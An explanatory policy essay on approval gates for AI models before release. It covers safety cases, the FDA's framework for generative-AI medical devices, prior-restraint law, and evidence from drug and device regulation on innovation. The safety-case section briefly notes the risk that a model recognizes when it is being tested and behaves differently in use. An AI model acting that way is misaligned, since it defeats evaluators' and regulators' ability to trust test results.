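A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. The regulator asks the developer to explain why its own system won't cause a disaster, then looks for flaws in the argument, instead of setting the same tests for everyone. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion and fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988.

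In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues described several arguments that an AI developer could make in a safety case. The developer could show that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it would behave well even with the ability and opportunity to do harm. A developer can support the first argument mostly with tests of ability, but can no longer make it once a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The last argument depends on the model behaving in use as it did in testing, so it is a serious problem if the model can recognize when it is being tested. OpenAI introduced safety cases for its own work in 2026.

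This approach suits a product with many uses because the argument can cover the model's tools, its users and the developer's monitoring. But a company can start from the conclusion that its product is safe and collect evidence to match. A British military aircraft, a Nimrod, had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the hazard that probably caused the fire. A regulator would need staff who could challenge an AI developer's argument, though both sides could still fail to foresee a harm.

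### The FDA's attempt with generative AI

The FDA is working on the same problem for medical devices that use generative AI. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the agency acknowledges that such a device may have too many possible inputs and outputs for the usual testing to be practical, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The agency would still judge the finished product that users receive, not the general-purpose model underneath, which makes this an application gate.

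The paper grades risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. A heart-risk score that leaves the next step to a doctor would rank lower than software that tells a patient to go to hospital. The risk can change during use. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that a chatbot may begin with general information and become more directive as the conversation continues.

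The FDA is considering testing these products with a method loosely based on how doctors qualify. A device would first be tested on a set of *benchmarks*, reusable tests of its medical knowledge, reasoning and safety. The company would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions, for example by running the device on past patients' data or by using "shadow deployment", in which the device runs alongside a clinic's staff but its answers don't affect anyone's care. Riskier devices might need a full clinical study.

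A trial published in 2026 by Andrew Bean and colleagues shows why the second step is essential. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. Working alone, the AI models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group that used whatever sources they liked. Some users left out important details, and others didn't follow good advice. An exam score for the model alone would not have revealed the problem. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking questions.

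Lenz objects that the paper doesn't explain how a company should set the standard that a device with varied outputs must meet, a question that ought to come before the choice of tests. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the paper doesn't specify how much evidence each level of risk requires or which software counts as a device. A general chatbot that answers medical questions could therefore remain outside device regulation.

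The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That is reasonable for software whose problems appear only in use. If the device records its own answers, monitoring is also easier to arrange than a follow-up drug trial. But drug companies have left some promised studies unfinished, so it is risky to rely on promises made before approval. Lenz recalls that the FDA has offered device makers a similar trade before but has been reluctant to accept it in practice.

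When a device is built on another company's model, that company could voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file about the model. The file would help reviewers, but Applied Clinical Trials (2026) explains that submitting one would not authorise the model for any medical use. The device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective, perhaps without being able to inspect the model.

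The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the country's largest business federation, supports grading risk by a device's independence and the consequences of its use, but dislikes general "competency" as a concept. It wants companies to test the specific tasks a device is meant to do, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, and to identify where the device is unreliable. It also opposes treating a device as riskier just because patients use it, and fears that sharp lines between risk levels would lead companies to design around them.

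The Chamber is right that passing a broad exam doesn't make software competent in the way a doctor is. Testing by task would also restore much of what intended use provides. But patients will ask a conversational device about things outside its listed tasks, so the FDA would need to test whether the device recognises those questions and declines to answer them. The Chamber's members also include companies that would pay for the tests.

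The American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy that AI should assist doctors and not make decisions on its own, which would keep a doctor as the second check. It has also called for oversight of generative AI in proportion to risk. However, Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for how their devices perform, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. If so, doctors may be a weaker safeguard here than they are for off-label drugs, because they can read a drug's studies but can't easily tell when a model's fluent answer is wrong.

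None of this is policy yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes itself as a basis for discussion and doesn't say whether the agency would need new legal powers. Covington expects that formal rules could take years, as they did for earlier AI devices.

### Is approval a form of censorship?

A chatbot produces mostly words, so some critics object that requiring approval before release would be censorship. American courts are very suspicious of *prior restraint*, a rule that stops people from speaking or publishing without official permission. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for approving films. It held that a censor must act quickly, go to court to justify a ban, and leave the final decision to a judge who rules promptly.

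Courts have extended some First Amendment protection to software. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that requiring a licence to publish encryption code was an unlawful prior restraint, although the full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. Another appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. By this reasoning, a researcher who publishes a model's weights also has a claim to protection.

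The main reply is that a government may regulate what software does even if the software also expresses something. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function. A government could use the same distinction to defend an approval test of whether a model can break into computers, but not a test of its political opinions. China's security assessment would almost certainly be unconstitutional in the United States.

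Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers count as speech. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let a lawsuit proceed against Character.AI, brought by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after using its chatbots. Conway said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbots' output was speech. This was an early ruling by one trial judge, and the case concerned compensation for harm, which is easier to defend than a ban on release. Users may also have their own right to receive information, even if a chatbot wrote it.

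The FDA controls what companies may claim on a drug's label, but in *United States v. Caronia* (2012) an appeals court overturned a salesman's conviction for promoting a drug for unapproved uses, because the government had prosecuted him for his words. The AI Now Institute suggests that requiring approval before sale may be safer under the First Amendment than requiring it before marketing. But giving away open weights involves no sale, and is the kind of release most like publishing.

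The regulator's procedure may matter as much as the test. The June 2026 order against Anthropic had no published standard and no deadline for a decision, so it would fare badly if a court applied the *Freedman* rules. Anthropic's proposal comes closer to meeting them because emergency restrictions under it would lapse unless a court upheld them.

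## Would a gate on release leave research unslowed?

A release gate doesn't forbid any experiments, but it can change how much research a company does and what it studies. Companies pay for research partly because they expect to sell the results, so a rule about selling changes what research is worth to them. Economists have been measuring this effect for drugs since the 1970s, and more recently for medical devices.

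### How a ban on selling reaches the laboratory

Waiting for approval delays revenue, which leaves a company less money for its next project. The regulator's required tests cost money and take up researchers' time. Investors may want a higher return because the regulator could refuse the product or take years to decide. The company also waits longer to learn from its users, who find faults that its own tests missed.

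AI models are research tools as well as products, so delaying a model's release could also slow work outside the company. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a 2026 essay, argues that delaying a frontier model could hold back progress across the economy. The people waiting would include biologists, programmers and academics who study how models fail.

A gate on release can also speed up research in some ways. Companies run more experiments when a regulator demands proof, and the results may teach other researchers something. While a launch is postponed, engineers have fewer customers to support, and chips that would have run the product can run experiments instead.

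### What happened to drug research after 1962

The best-known study, published by Sam Peltzman in 1973, examined the 1962 law that required companies to prove their drugs worked. Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to estimate how the number of new drugs responded to demand, such as the number of prescriptions. He then predicted how many new drugs companies would have introduced after 1962 without the law. According to *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm*, a web page critical of the agency, he predicted 41 a year, but the actual average was 16. Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

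Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas objected in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978) that the model considered only demand, so any other cause of a fall in new drugs would be counted as an effect of regulation. Chemists might already have found the easiest drugs. Thalidomide had made doctors and companies more cautious, and advances in toxicology had made testing more expensive whatever the law required. The FDA gave another explanation, that the number of important new drugs had not fallen, but the evidence for this was weak. Peltzman had found that, both before and after the law, fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective, so the law can't have screened out many useless ones.

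Grabowski and his co-authors used Britain for comparison. British companies faced the same scientific difficulties and fear of another thalidomide, but until 1971 they didn't have to prove that a drug worked. The table shows the number of new drugs discovered and introduced in each country per dollar of research, with 1966–70 set at 100.

| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 594 | 283 |
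| 1962–66 | 138 | 160 |
| 1966–70 | 100 | 100 |
| 1970–74 | 74 | 42 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, research productivity fell to about a sixth of its earlier level in the United States and about a third in Britain. After allowing for the British trend, Grabowski and colleagues estimated that regulation had raised the cost of each new American drug by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. This accounted for more than a third of the total increase, and other causes accounted for the rest. Research productivity in Britain fell sharply after 1971, when Britain tightened its own law, which is also consistent with regulation being a cause.

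The comparison is imperfect because the British figures include only two years before 1962, and Britain began reviewing the safety of new drugs in 1963. Grabowski and his co-authors attributed none of the British decline to regulation, which probably made their estimate for the United States too low.

American drug companies kept doing research, and their spending on it rose severalfold over the period. The number of new drugs fell, so each one cost much more to develop. The 1962 law tightened the rules for trials as well as for sale, and these studies can't separate the effects of the two. A gate on release alone might have had a smaller effect.

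### Delay changes what companies study

A long wait before sale can also push research towards projects that finish quickly. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, tested this with American data on cancer trials from 1973 to 2011. The FDA usually wants proof that a cancer drug helps patients live longer, so trials take longest in patients who would survive for years without it. In two prostate cancer studies from 2011, the trial in patients with advanced disease took 3 years, while the one in patients with early disease took 18 years.

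Researchers had run nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread to other parts of the body, where about 10% of patients survive five years. They had run about 6,000 for cancers that had not spread, where about 70% survive that long, and only about 500 to prevent cancer.

The length of trials, rather than a lack of scientific opportunities, seems to explain why early cancers get less research. Budish and his co-authors looked at cancers for which the FDA accepts a quicker surrogate measure than survival. Among these, cancers with longer survival times did not get less research. Privately funded trials also fell off more steeply than publicly funded ones as survival times rose. They estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the missing research.

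They offer two explanations. Managers may care too much about quick returns, and a patent usually starts to run long before the drug goes on sale, so a long trial uses up part of it. The patent problem also affects devices. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review from November 2026, describes an economic model of Europe's device rules in which three extra years of protection for the riskiest devices would raise development effort by about 13%. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, but until 2026 the claim that slower European reviews reduced innovation had relied mostly on companies' own reports.

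Patents matter less for AI models, but a model's lead over its rivals also runs out over time. A 30-day review would use up about a third of the 93-day lead over open-weight models that Raschka measured, and a 156-day review would use up all of it. If a gate delays every closed model equally, each still spends as long on the market before its successor arrives, so developers lose their advantage mainly to competitors that the gate doesn't cover.

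Developers might also choose projects that qualify for a short review. Boeing updated the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft partly because certification would be faster. An AI developer could similarly make a series of small changes to an approved model and put off trying a new design that might be safer.

### What happened when device rules got lighter

In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Stern found that the first company to enter a new market for high-risk medical devices waited 7.2 months (34%) longer for approval than the companies that followed. Stern roughly estimated that such a delay costs at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. The novelty of the technology had little to do with the wait. Approval was quicker once the FDA had published guidelines, so some of the delay came from uncertainty that the agency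 could remove.

Small companies were less willing to enter a market first. *Counting the costs and opportunities of medical tech regulation*, a Smith School of Business summary of Stern's work, reports that companies short of money were 25% to 52% less common among first entrants than among followers.

In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) studied what happened when the FDA moved established types of device into a lower class. Rogers compared them with similar devices whose class hadn't changed and with others that the FDA reclassified later. For moves from class III to class II, the main analysis used only those the FDA had started itself, to avoid cases in which companies had asked for the change because they already had products ready.

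| Outcome | Class III to class II | Class II to class I |
|---|---|---|
| New technology | Patent filings and FDA submissions rose by 140% to 315% | Patent filings rose modestly |
| Companies new to the FDA's device process | Rose by 600% | Rose by 72% |
| Serious harm to patients | No significant change | Fell |

Rogers attributes the surprising fall in serious harm partly to legal liability. Companies lost a legal defence when their devices no longer needed clearance, so they had more reason to avoid injuring people. Large companies, which had the most to lose in a lawsuit, improved most.

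The devices had been in use for years and manufacturers already knew how they tended to fail, so these results don't show that frontier AI would be safer without a gate. Rogers expects early reclassification to raise both innovation and risk when people are still discovering a technology's faults, as they are with frontier AI. The study does suggest that an AI regulator should move a type of model to lighter rules once its dangers are well understood.

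Strict testing can also be worth the delay it causes. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2018) compares the markets for coronary stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open, in the United States and the European Union. The US required more testing, so American doctors got new stents later but knew more about them. In the paper's model, the American requirements were close to the best balance between knowledge and delay, and Europe would have gained from more testing. AI tests could have a similar benefit, but only if regulators publish enough of the results for buyers and other researchers to learn from them.

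Stern and Rogers provide reasonable support for the critics' claim that approval favours large companies, but the critics' claim about speed is weaker. The essay against an FDA for AI contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with AI models that "come and go in just 10-15 months". The first figure covers everything from discovery to approval, while the second is how long a model stays in use. A fair comparison would set the FDA's ten-month review against those 10 to 15 months, and ten months would still be a long delay relative to a model's time in use.

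A gate can even help a leading company by keeping out imitators. In *Peltzman Revisited*, Casey Mulligan studied the effects of American regulators making it easier to sell generic drugs, which are cheap copies of drugs whose patents have expired. Prices fell, but Mulligan estimated that the competition also discouraged innovation, though consumers still gained more than they lost. An AI gate that kept distilled copies off the market could similarly leave the leading developer with more money for research, at its customers' expense.

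### Who pays for AI research

OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). By that measure, sales covered slightly less than half of the $20.9 billion it spent. Anthropic came much closer to breaking even, with revenue of about $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. The two companies count sales through partners differently, but that should affect revenue and costs alike.

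New models bring in much of the money. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the increase, of almost 50% in three months, to growing demand for OpenAI's newer models and business products. If all of OpenAI's growth had come from new models, and a gate had delayed each of them by a month, third-quarter revenue would have been about $1.1 billion lower, assuming a steady rate of growth. That is 5% of what the company spent. Because revenue had nearly tripled in a year, a ten-month delay would have lowered it by about $6 billion, or more than a quarter of spending.

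Both figures are probably too high, because price cuts also attracted customers. But they leave out the reaction of investors, who fund what sales don't cover. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off any stock market listing until 2027. Investors who accept that price are paying largely for products that don't exist yet. They could worry more about a regulator refusing one of those products than about losing a month's sales, and they would worry more if the regulator's standard were secret than if it were published.

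The two interruptions of summer 2026 had no obvious effect on revenue. Fable 5 was offline for most of the last three weeks of a quarter in which Anthropic's revenue grew by 144%, according to Dina. OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-5.6 continued through the first eight days of its record quarter. Customers could still use older models in both cases, and nobody knows what the companies would have earned without the interruptions. The interruptions were also too short to show how a routine review of several months would affect research budgets.

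### Research that needs no customers

An unreleased model can still help with research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's coding agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in its research organisation. Before June, the agents had worked less in total than the humans. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices.

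Those figures measure how long the agents ran, not how much they achieved. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes them as more than three days of research output per human day, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI's data support. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed human help. OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments than ever, but the company also had more computing power. The newsletter The Rundown AI points out that there was no controlled comparison with competitors.

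A second report in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gives a better measure. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they received, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

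The reports don't specify how much of this work unreleased models did. But agents can write code and monitor training runs just as well if a regulator has refused to approve them for sale.

Restricting one model may not leave computers idle. On 7 August, OpenAI limited work on Astra, an unreleased model, to more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing power it gave to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2% in the training work it measured. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. OpenAI was restricting research, not sale, but a company that couldn't use its chips to serve a new model to customers would probably find other uses for them as quickly.

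A gate on release could speed up a developer's research at first and slow it later. Computers and staff that would have served customers are available for research at once, but the lost revenue reduces what the company can buy next year. A company with patient investors could put off the slowdown for a long time.

### A hidden race or a calmer one?

If a new model can't go on sale for months but can help build its successor, developers have a reason to compete over internal use. Suppose a new model lets its developer do research 50% faster. During a ten-month review, the developer would do research that would otherwise have taken 15 months, gaining five months on outsiders without the model. During a one-month review, it would gain only about two weeks. The advantage over universities and start-ups could grow with the length of the review. Rival laboratories would have internal models of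 their own, but none could tell how good the others' were, and each might hurry for fear that the others' were better.

A gate that applies to every company could calm the race by reducing the reward for cutting tests short to launch first. Even a company that cares mostly about internal use needs money for chips, and OpenAI still gets nearly half of its money from customers. Some people inside the laboratories would welcome an outside limit. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

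The regulator's procedure could decide which effect is stronger. If it reviewed applications strictly in order of arrival, companies would race to apply. Stern notes that earlier studies found a regulatory advantage for drug companies that moved early, the opposite of the pattern in devices. A regulator that learned from the first application and then approved similar models faster would give developers a reason to let someone else go first. The regulator could also require each company to finish a set of tests before joining the queue.

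Which of these is happening would show up in what developers do before they apply.

| What to measure | If the race has moved inside | If the race has calmed |
|---|---|---|
| Time a model spends in internal use before its developer applies | Longer, mostly for building new models | Longer only because of extra testing |
| Share of computing power used for the developer's own research | Rises | Stays level or falls |
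| Monthly improvement in the best internal model | Stays level or rises | Falls |
| Spending on safety tests | Falls behind spending on research | Keeps pace or grows faster |

Most of this information is private. OpenAI says that it and other companies should have to report publicly on their progress towards AI that improves itself. To make a comparison, a regulator would need such reports from both before and after the gate took effect. Even then, a study like Rogers' would be difficult, because there are only about five frontier developers in the United States, whereas Rogers could compare many types of device.

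For now, the length of the review seems the best guide. A month of exclusive internal use gives a developer little more than it already gets from testing a model before launch. A ten-month review would give the hidden race much more time to develop, unless the law also covered internal use.

### Competition between countries

After 1962, American drug companies increasingly introduced the drugs they discovered in Britain before the United States, or instead of it. Grabowski and colleagues also report that American companies significantly increased their research in Britain and other countries in the 1970s. The shift took years, partly because American law made it hard to export a drug still under review. An AI developer could offer a hosted model abroad almost immediately, so if a gate covered only American customers, foreigners might get the newest American models first. If it covered an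 American developer's releases everywhere, foreign companies could win customers while the developer waited.

How many customers foreign developers won would depend on how long the review lasted and how close their models were to American ones. During a ten-month review, American developers could lose foreign sales that help pay for research. Governments could replace some of that money, and Budish and his co-authors found that long delays discourage publicly funded research less than private research. But governments often want something in return, and might steer AI research towards military use.

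Under a mandatory gate, American officials could have early access to a new model for as long as the review lasted, not just for the 30 days in the June order. An exemption like the one for military aircraft could also let them keep using a model that was never released to the public. They could use these models to repair government computers or to break into another country's.

Foreign governments would know less about what American models can do than they do now. When a developer releases a model, rivals can measure its abilities. If the best models stayed inside laboratories and government agencies, Chinese officials would have to guess how far ahead the United States was, and might speed up their own programme in case the gap was large. The secrecy would also help the United States by hindering distillation and giving defenders longer to prepare.

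A gate that prevented a disaster could protect a country's research as well as its people. In 1973 the economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate committee that thalidomide had made companies and doctors so cautious that they would have tried fewer adventurous drugs even if "the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". A serious accident with a released AI model could frighten customers and investors in the same way, and lead to much harsher rules than a 30-day review. The benefit of preventing such an accident is hard to measure, whereas a company can calculate the revenue it loses during a review.
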